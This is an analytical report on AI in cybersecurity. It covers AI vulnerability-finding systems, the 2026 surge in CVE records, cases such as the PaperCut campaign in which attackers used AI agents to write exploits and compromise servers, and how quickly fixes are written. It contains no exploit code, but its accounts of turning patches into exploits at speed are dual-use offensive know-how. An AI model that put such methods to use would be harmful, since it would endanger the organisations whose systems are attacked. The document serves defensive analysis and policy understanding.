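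## AI systems that find vulnerabilities

An attacker who has a patch knows roughly where the flaw is, but someone looking for an undiscovered flaw has to search the whole program and may find nothing. For years, researchers who automated this search relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on millions of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Since 2024 they have added language models, and by 2026 about nine in ten flaws reported by the best systems were real. It is much harder to say how much AI contributed to that year's surge in disclosed vulnerabilities.

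### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 together with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Each team had to build a system that could find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, each finalist received $2 million to spend a year improving its system. The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August.

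The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 vulnerabilities in real programs such as curl, which transfers files over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelled on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised them (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. The other 32 limited the search to a recent change, and eight of those contained no planted flaw. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

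To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or hang. The system didn't have to take control of anything, so a proof in this competition is much less than a working exploit. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the software.

A proof earned up to 2 points and a correct patch up to 6. Systems could earn another point by judging whether a bug report from a different tool was valid. Correctly grouping everything about one flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong grouping could lose as many. Proofs and patches lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. A system also lost points on a task if many of its submissions were wrong, but only about 6% if half were wrong.

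### How Atlantis worked

The winner was Atlantis, built by Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe how it got from source code to a patch:

1. **Build.** Atlantis compiles the program in several versions. Some record which parts of the code an input reaches, and others stop at the first memory error.
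2. **Search.** Several fuzzers run in parallel. They keep any input that reaches new code and make further variations of it. Language models read the code and write scripts that produce inputs in the right format. Atlantis also uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that would send the program down a chosen path.
3. **Confirm.** Atlantis runs each crashing input again. If the task concerns a recent change, it checks that the older version doesn't crash. It then compares the functions that were running at the moment of the crash, to discard inputs that trigger the same flaw.
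4. **Patch.** Several AI agents with different approaches try to write a fix.
5. **Test.** Atlantis rebuilds the program with the fix, then runs the crashing input and the project's own tests. If everything passes, it submits the patch and the proof together.

A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs a second but rarely produces a valid one when the input has to be compressed, encoded or laid out like a PDF file. A language model can read the code that checks the format and write a suitable input, but it may also report a flaw that doesn't exist. If the input crashes the program, that confirms the flaw without relying on the model's judgement. In the final, only 118 of the 1,003 candidate proofs in Atlantis's logs passed the organisers' check.

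### Results of the final

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, so some accounts still put the share found at 77%.

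The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. Using the full competition data, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides for the award ceremony, defines this as the cost per successful submission. Each of the seven teams could submit a proof, a patch and a grouping for the same flaw, and these were all counted separately. Altogether, the teams spent $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count. Of that total, $82,000 went on language models, and most of the rest paid for computers to build and run the programs.

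The table uses Kim and colleagues' figures. Spending includes the cost of writing patches.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Total spending | Spending per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $103,300 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $39,600 | $1,400 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $31,800 | $900 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | $75,400 | $2,700 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $57,800 | $2,100 |
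| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $39,800 | $1,000 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

The scores poorly reflect how well each system could find flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug found two fewer flaws than the winner but came sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Lacrosse stopped working when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. The performance of both Trail of Bits and Theori dropped partway through, probably after a Wireshark task whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

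### What planted flaws can show

A discovery rate such as 86% can be calculated only when the flaws are planted, because the organisers then know how many there are to find. The total number of flaws in real software is unknown, so nobody can measure the share that a system misses.

The significance of the 86% depends on how hard the planted flaws were to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same programs, and it triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. It triggered 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, which is a better measure of what AI added than the 86%.

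Fifteen of those 22 were in tasks that limited the search to a recent change, and the changes containing planted flaws were at most about 1,400 lines long. Checking new code is a realistic job for a maintainer, but it is much easier than searching a program of several million lines. The systems did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption and encoding, because the models' small errors added up.

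Planted flaws also resemble kinds of flaws that the people who planted them already knew about. Some in the final were simple backdoors labelled with the word "flag". Finding planted flaws doesn't show whether a system would recognise a new kind of mistake, or whether an attacker could exploit the crash.

AI-written patches can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked it for fixes. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, often because the patch stopped one crash without correcting its cause. Even the most accurate teams in the final got 16 to 21% of their patches wrong.

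The competition quickly becomes outdated as a measure of cost. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 post in which Brown, writing for the security company RunSybil, describes reproducing top results from the competition for $600 with generally available models.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

The semifinal in August 2024 had also turned up one real bug, in the database engine SQLite (DARPA, 2024). This prompted researchers at Project Zero and Google DeepMind to try their own AI agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. It found an unknown, exploitable memory flaw, which Google Project Zero (2024) believed was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

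The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code as a starting point and asked it to look for related problems that might remain, since attackers often find new flaws close to old ones. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the surrounding code and tried to adapt an existing test. When the test failed because an extension was missing, the agent switched to a different part of SQLite and eventually wrote a one-line database query that crashed the program. SQLite uses the number −1 to mark a special column, but one function treated it as an ordinary column number and wrote outside its memory. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard about it, before it reached any official release.

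Years of fuzzing had missed this flaw, partly because the usual harness didn't include the affected component. The researchers then fuzzed that component for 150 CPU-hours and still didn't find the flaw. Even so, they thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. By the end of October 2026, Big Sleep's public tracker listed 87 reports, and developers had fixed 82.

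### XBOW's bug reports

Big Sleep could read the source code, but the security company XBOW tested its system on live websites with no inside knowledge. It did this through HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities and often pay for them. In mid-2025 the system reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking.

XBOW separates finding a flaw from confirming it. For example, if the system reports that an attacker could make a website run code in a visitor's browser, a separate program opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the code runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, says in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that he has "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" that report a vulnerability.

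XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports. The organisations had reached a verdict on 886:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Lbath and colleagues report that 72% of submissions were judged genuine. That is correct only if all duplicates count as genuine, which is reasonable but generous. Excluding duplicates gives 433 of 678, or 64%. Either figure contradicts XBOW's statement in the same post that the organisations confirmed every submission as a real security issue. XBOW's staff also reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules required, so the share would probably have been lower without their review.

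If all the duplicates were genuine, other people had already reported nearly a third of the real flaws XBOW submitted. This is far above the old estimate that outsiders rediscover 5.7% of secret zero-days in a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many people search the same websites for the same common mistakes. But someone who found a flaw of this kind could not have assumed that nobody else had found it.

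### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Given access to a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, picks out places where the program might fail and tests them. It then writes a report, often with a working exploit.

Independent security firms assessed 1,752 of its findings and confirmed about 1,590 (90.6%) as real flaws, according to Lbath and colleagues. The other 165 or so were false alarms. The search covered code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. XBOW's 72% came from websites, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure progress on the same task.

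The 90.6% also isn't comparable with the 86% in DARPA's final, because it is the share of reported flaws that were real, not the share of real flaws that the model reported. A system that reports ten flaws, nine of them real, scores 90% whether the program contains ten flaws or a thousand. The figure gives maintainers reason to take such reports seriously, but it doesn't measure how many flaws remain for an attacker to find.

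Other systems now do as well on this measure. In October 2026, a published setup using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was run on one company's code, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. In 2025, only about 5% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl were valid, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about AI-generated "slop". By October 2026, Stenberg said curl was receiving a large volume of good reports, though most concerned flaws of low or medium severity.

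People who work in security were divided over Mythos Preview. Within a month of its launch, governments had met banks to assess the danger. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found a more measured reaction inside the security industry, where some called the wider alarm overblown.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, but that its practical benefit for finding vulnerabilities was unclear. Companies with access to Mythos disclosed many more vulnerabilities, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A company that spent ten times as much on looking for flaws would find more of them even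 with an older model.

Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms rules out some other explanations for the extra disclosures, such as a worldwide change in reporting. It doesn't resolve Epoch AI's objection, because the firms with early access received the model and the credits together. A better test would compare an older model with Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget.

### The surge in CVE records

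From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Lbath and colleagues found growth in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue records. Six of those issuers accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

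The share of new records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and it still rose when the comparison was limited to the same issuers and types of flaw. Severe bugs that had been in the code for at least ten years appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Much of that increase comes from the growth in records overall, but old bugs also made up a larger share of the records that researchers could date. Outside the Linux kernel, they could date only 2 to 3% of records.

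Few vulnerability records list an AI system as the finder. There were 268 in 2025 and 2,290 from January to October 2026, when they made up 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's records. The increase of about 2,000 equals 4% of the total growth in records.

This is a lower bound, and the true share could be many times larger. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, usually a person or a company, and finders don't have to disclose that they used a model. Vendors searching their own code have even less reason to credit a tool. The number of records that vendors issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold in any year since 2019. The number from third parties grew 1.6-fold in 2026. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

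The records credit 10,326 different finders in 2026, up from 3,987, and 70% of the credits went to finders who had never received one before. That share had been falling since 2022. AI models that let beginners find real flaws would produce this pattern, but the records don't show which newcomers used one.

Even a complete record would sometimes leave it unclear whether a language model or another tool found a flaw. Google (2024) described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as one of the first that language models had discovered in critical software. The models had helped write the code that directed a fuzzer, and the fuzzer triggered the flaw, so someone could reasonably credit either with the discovery.

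AI can also affect who finds a flaw by changing where human researchers search. Mosk followed outside researchers who had searched only the code of companies that later received Mythos Preview. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Humans found those additional flaws, but they might not have searched that software if AI hadn't taken over the search of their usual targets.

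Other causes probably contributed to the surge. An issuer that clears a backlog publishes more records even if nobody finds more flaws, and publicity about AI may have drawn more people into searching for flaws, with or without AI. If AI had found every vulnerability above the 2025 level and none of the others, its share would be about 56%. The actual share could be higher, because AI may also have found flaws that people would otherwise have reported.

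### Whether the supply is running out

In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, a large enough search will eventually remove most of them, and attackers will have few left to find. If they are plentiful, defenders can fix thousands a month without making the next one much harder to find.

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has gone through existing code. Lbath and colleagues cite a graph that Adkins, a security executive at Google, posted in August 2026, and Corbet's report from that year's meeting of Linux maintainers. These practitioners argue that most of the flaws now appearing are a backlog that built up over decades and that older methods couldn't find. Vendors can also check new code before releasing it, as SQLite's developers in effect did with Big Sleep's first find, so the backlog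 needn't build up again.

Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) takes the opposing view that fixing flaws one at a time will never eliminate them all, because programmers keep writing new code and patches can introduce new flaws. Stenberg has raised similar doubts.

The surge could pass without the flaws running out. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, finders remove 40% of those present each year, and programmers then add 100 new ones. Finders remove 400 flaws in the first year, 280 in the second and 208 in the third. Removals eventually settle at 100 a year, matching the number added, and the program starts each year with 250 flaws. If better tools removed 80% a year, it would start each year with 125. Getting close to zero would also require programmers to stop adding flaws.

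Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether finding vulnerabilities depletes the supply. Rescorla (2005) found no clear depletion in mature software, while Ozment and Schechter (2006) found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited it for years. Both studies predate the present tools, and a search that finds nothing may mean only that one method has found all the flaws it can. Fuzzing, for example, had reached what Project Zero called "a natural saturation point" in SQLite before Big Sleep found a flaw there by other means.

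There is no sign so far that the stock of old flaws is running out. If it were, the bugs people find should be getting younger. Instead, among the records that Lbath and colleagues could date, the share of flaws at least ten years old rose by 6 to 9 percentage points in 2026, and the total number of records was still climbing in October. A few months of intensive searching may be too short for exhaustion to show, however. Disclosure also lags behind discovery. A month after receiving Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners had identified more than 10,000 severe flaws but had not yet made most of them public.

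## How attackers have used AI to exploit vulnerabilities

Investigators documented three cases in 2026 in which attackers used AI to develop exploits. In the best-documented case, an attacker broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting work on two newly disclosed flaws in printing software. Google counted more exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. It suspects that AI has helped attackers exploit disclosed vulnerabilities faster, but its totals don't measure how long the exploits took to write.

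Attackers had used AI for parts of their work before then. According to CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025), a China-aligned group used a commercial AI coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into nearly thirty organisations, and succeeded at several. The 2026 cases are more informative about the time to exploit, because most involve a particular flaw with a known disclosure date.

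### BeyondTrust, February 2026

An AI research agent called Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. The flaw let an outsider run commands without logging in. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven days. The groups stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

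As far as anyone has shown, AI was involved only in the discovery. Neither Markovic nor Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports any sign that the six groups used it to write their exploits. Four days isn't unusually fast either, since half of the public exploits in Householder and colleagues' 2020 study appeared within two days. The case is better evidence that AI-assisted research also helps attackers, who can use the flaws it finds on any machine whose owner is slow to patch.

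### A zero-day exploit written with AI, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes well-known criminals planning a mass attack together. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second login step, often a code from a phone) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google doesn't name the tool.

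The main evidence of AI use is the style of the code. The script contained many explanatory comments like those in a programming course, textbook formatting, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google's analysts concluded with high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They thought it was probably not Google's own model, Gemini.

The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, since criminals rarely add explanations for beginners to their tools. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google's analysts also point to the type of flaw. A programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the two-factor authentication rule. Fuzzing would miss this mistake because it doesn't cause a crash, but a language model or a person could notice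 the contradiction by reading the code.

The criminals who Google says used AI to build a zero-day exploit may never have used it successfully. The exploit required a valid login, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Google told the vendor, which released a patch. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. It doesn't say when the criminals started, so it's unclear whether AI saved them time.

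Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) quotes a Google analyst as saying that for every zero-day traceable to AI there are "probably many more out there". That is plausible, since an AI-written script without the telltale notes would look like any other. A count of AI-built exploits based on style will therefore mostly include those of careless attackers.

### PaperCut, August and September 2026

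PaperCut makes software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, it disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server running the software. SC Media's *PaperCut issues emergency patches for actively exploited critical vulnerability* reports that attackers were already exploiting them. PaperCut issued a second round of emergency patches the next day, after outside researchers helped it address ways to bypass the first.

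Security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. This showed how quickly others could do the same. watchTowr, a security company that worked on the patches, now regards this as normal and writes that a code comparison, an advisory or even a credible rumour is often enough to produce an exploit, "given enough tokens" (the units of text that AI companies bill for).

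The mass attack began four days after disclosure. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since early July, when someone was using it against other companies' products. GreyNoise could date each step to the minute or better.

| Time (UTC) | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | 0 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and the software |
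| 31 August, 15:54 | 1 h 10 min | Exploit development is under way |
| 31 August, 16:35 | 1 h 50 min | The attacker builds a private test network |
| 31 August, 18:39 | 3 h 55 min | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | 6 h 15 min | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | 17 h 45 min | Mass campaign starts, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in an hour |
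| 2 September, 15:45 | 49 h | Last break-in of the second day |

The attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers. GreyNoise traced them to 395 organisations in 48 countries, and 204 of the servers belonged to schools and other educational institutions. The attacker collected login credentials from 280 of the servers but gained full control of the surrounding network at only 12 organisations.

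The evidence for AI is much stronger here than for the May exploit. GreyNoise observed hundreds of AI agents running a DeepSeek model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reached a similar conclusion from files the attacker had left in a public directory. They included progress notes that an AI assistant had evidently written for its user, including one that recorded the user interrupting a long scan.

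Those interruptions also show that a person was supervising. GreyNoise's timeline records the software prompting the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber found no new attack technique and no evidence that a model had discovered the flaws or chosen the victims by itself. It thinks AI helped most by reducing the labour of a large campaign. For example, the project's notes sorted 291 failed attacks by cause, so that the next attempt could deal with each cause separately. A human team could do the same, but would need many more hours.

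The attacker didn't fully control the agents. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia, yet 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries.

Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have needed without AI, so the four hours don't measure how much time AI saved. A public exploit was also available by 1 September, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026), and Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker started using a public exploit when the original proved unreliable. An attacker who couldn't write an exploit could therefore have compromised at least some of the later victims.

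The first break-in came about four days after the PaperCut advisory, but the attacker started work only four hours before it. Writing the exploit twice as fast would have brought the break-in forward by two hours at most. Starting on the day of disclosure would have brought it forward by about four days, leaving most PaperCut customers almost no time to react.

The usual statistics on time to exploit would not capture any of this. Someone else had exploited the flaws before disclosure, so Mandiant's measure would be negative however long the later attacker took. Beazley Security (2026) notes that CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on 31 August, the day the campaign began. A measure that counts the days from disclosure to CISA's listing would therefore show about four days, even if the mass attack had come a month later.

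Security Affairs' *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* reports that about 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations Huntress tracks ran version 23 or earlier, for which the company had not produced a fix. Their owners could only take the server off the internet or limit who could reach it.

### An automated system for patches, November 2026

CyberInsider reports that, as of early September, Google had not seen anyone fully automate an attack, from discovering a zero-day to using it against a real target. Ten weeks later, Google described a system that came close (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. It monitors popular web applications for new patches, looks for the flaw each patch corrects, drafts an exploit and launches it.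 Google considers this the first time it has seen attackers automate the whole sequence "without a human in the loop".

The system starts from patches, so it automates the exploitation of n-days rather than the search for zero-days. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days, because each one involves only a limited amount of material to analyse.

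The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear how much of the data came from exploits that AI wrote, because the server also held password-guessing tools, which need no exploit. The configuration file contained a note in Russian describing the project as a pilot. Neither Markovic nor Riley gives the number of victims or the time from a patch to an attack, which are both needed to judge how well the system works.

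Other attackers have used AI tools made for security testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations. According to Markovic, such tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adjust when a target responds unexpectedly. Markovic also reports that defenders now have to sort through many AI-written exploits that don't work. Attackers who rely on these exploits also lose time.

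### Google's totals for 2026

Individual cases can't show whether AI has changed attacks in general. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) compares disclosures and attacks across two periods between January 2025 and August 2026. Markovic and Greig report the main figures. The table adds monthly rates because the periods differ in length.

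| | All of 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 (10.6 a month) | 141 (17.6 a month) |
| Of these, rated High Risk by Google | 28 (2.3 a month) | 75 (9.4 a month) |
| All other ratings | 99 (8.3 a month) | 66 (8.3 a month) |
| Zero-days | About 8 a month | About 11 a month |

The whole increase in the monthly rate comes from flaws that Google rates High Risk. Google gives this rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and usually on a large scale, with serious direct effects and no major obstacles. Attackers exploited four times as many of these flaws per month as in 2025, while the rate for other flaws did not change.

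Greig describes the totals as flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period. Attackers therefore had at most eight months to exploit flaws from 2026 but up to a year for those from 2025, so the comparison, if anything, understates the increase.

Attacks are still rare. By the end of August, only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had been seen in an attack. VulnCheck's figure is higher, at 1.4%, but it includes attacks on older vulnerabilities.

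Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. If the zero-days are included in the same totals, they account for about three of the seven additional exploited flaws per month, and n-days for the other four. That narrowly supports Google's reading, but the monthly averages are rounded, so the true split could be closer to even. August was also exceptional, with 22 zero-days, and without it the monthly average for 2026 would have been nine or ten.

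Google states as a finding that quick attacks on high-risk flaws drove the increase, but is more cautious about AI's role, saying only that "it is possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches, advisories and proofs of concept. The reasoning is sensible, given how quickly models turned patches into exploits in laboratory tests, and Google has seen attackers try it. Its May report describes a North Korean military group, APT45, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept.

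None of this shows how many of the 141 flaws attackers exploited with AI's help. A simpler explanation for much of the rise is that attackers had far more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures grew from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Lbath and colleagues' count for 2025 averages about 4,000 a month, which would put the share exploited that year at roughly 0.27%, slightly higher than in 2026. If attackers kept exploiting the same small fraction of a growing number of flaws, they would exploit more n-days without getting any faster. AI would still be partly responsible, because people use it to find and report flaws.

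That explanation fits the High Risk flaws less well, because their exploitation rose fourfold while disclosures roughly doubled. The flaws that AI finds don't seem to account for the difference, since they are High Risk about as often as other flaws. According to Markovic, 97% of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered were rated Low or Medium, as were 97% of the rest, which leaves about 3% of each group for High Risk. Half of the AI group did let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Attackers seem to have become more active against the most useful flaws, and possible reasons include faster exploit writing, more attackers, more published exploit code and better detection.

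The time from disclosure to attack is a direct measure of whether attackers have become faster, and in the public catalogues it had not shortened by the middle of 2026. The PaperCut campaign came later, and it shows how an attacker could work much faster without any change appearing in the catalogues.

### What an attacker needs besides an exploit

To benefit from an exploit, an attacker needs a list of reachable computers that run the vulnerable software, a way past whatever else protects them, and a use for the access.

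AI has clearly helped attackers compile lists of targets. The PaperCut attacker had a first set of suspected targets within 34 minutes of starting and 1,005 possible addresses within two hours, while work on the exploit continued. Commercial services that scan the internet already made such searches easy, so the search was never the slow part. The agents merged lists from several sources, removed servers that didn't respond, and tracked which ones the attacker had already compromised.

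Many attackers who use AI agents get in without a new exploit. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* examines seven incidents and finds that weak passwords and badly configured login systems were the common way in. One attacker exploited a flaw in the AI tool Langflow, but its CVE number dates from 2025. Tenable has a reason to emphasise weak logins because it sells a product for finding them. Still, an attacker who can guess a password gains nothing from writing exploits faster, and the May zero-day also required a password.

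Once inside a network, agents can be very fast. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker gained full control of networks at 12 organisations, taking between five and 144 minutes each time. An American high school's network took seven minutes. SiliconANGLE describes another case from Google's September report, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up agents to scan for and collect credentials. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator.

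There were few full takeovers because defences stopped some attacks, including one on a website behind Cloudflare's filter, and because the attacker left many compromised servers alone, sometimes for days. GreyNoise attributes those delays entirely to the attacker not acting, so the agents had compromised more servers than their operator was ready to use.

GreyNoise could not tell what the access was for. The attacker may have meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to other criminals. All of these depend on other people deciding whether to pay and how much, and there is little evidence that AI has sped up those decisions. A partial exception is JADEPUFFER, the attacker in the Langflow case, who automated the extortion of database owners, although this doesn't make victims pay any sooner.

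AI tools that speed up attacks can also make attackers easier to catch. Google's analysts write that current tools "trade stealth for velocity" because they produce a lot of unusual traffic and leave recognisable code behind. A criminal who wants hundreds of victims in two days may accept that risk, but a spy who needs to stay hidden has less reason to use AI agents until they become harder to detect, which Google expects to happen.

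## How fast fixes are written and installed

Neither writing patches nor installing them has become noticeably faster. In the longest-running public record, vendors take about 100 days to fix a reported flaw, as they did in 2016. Organisations took longer to install urgent patches in 2025 than in 2024. AI systems can already write patches that maintainers accept, but drafting the code probably never took most of the time.

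### From report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative publishes the dates when it reported each flaw to the vendor and when the vendor fixed it. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. Among fixed flaws, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter has the highest quarterly median, 148 days, but the data cover only six weeks of that quarter and 28 fixed flaws.

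The programme allows vendors 120 days, so the typical fix arrives shortly before the deadline. Vendors may well plan around that date, in which case the flat trend is weak evidence of how fast they could work. Chrome's developers are much quicker. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that credit an AI system took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they include better evidence or concern flaws that are easier to fix.

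The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, so most of those 100 days must be spent on something other than writing the patch. The maintainer has to confirm the report, choose a fix that won't break existing software, test it on every supported version and release it. PHP's developers had been comparing possible fixes for one of the PHP2Shell flaws since 2024. Release schedules add delay. Microsoft publishes its security updates monthly and Oracle quarterly, so a fix that Oracle finishes the day after an update may wait three months for the next one.

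Maintainers never fix many of the reports they receive. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes by how their reports reach the people who own the code:

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
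| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of carefully selected reports and 5 to 26% of bulk reports. Syzbot, an automated fuzzer that tests the Linux kernel, had a similarly low rate before language models started reporting flaws, so AI didn't create this difference. The programmes also differ in the age, severity and validity of their reports. Project Zero's reports had been open for months or years when the fixes were counted, whereas many of Anthropic's were recent. XBOW's 12% leaves out 303 reports that organisations had accepted but not yet fixed.

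Even so, of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent maintainers by early November 2026, 4,458 remained unfixed. Unless maintainers work much faster, most of the flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027 will still be unpatched when its new, shorter deadlines expire.

Companies that search their own code do better at fixing flaws, because the people who find a flaw can pass it directly to the people who fix it. Lbath and colleagues point to Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft, which all shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own software.

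### Patches written by AI

Google's CodeMender is an AI agent that writes security fixes, tests whether each one removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and passes on only those that do. By October 2025 it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues, but this count of successes doesn't give an acceptance rate. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that helped find the PHP flaws. Maintainers also merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, a tool that adapts existing Linux kernel fixes to older versions, which is easier than writing new ones.

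The best published figure comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system for selected partners, whose users rolled back 0.53% of its fixes. The rollback rate can be very low even if many fixes are incomplete, because people roll back a fix when it visibly breaks something. A fix that leaves part of the flaw in place usually causes no trouble until an attacker finds it.

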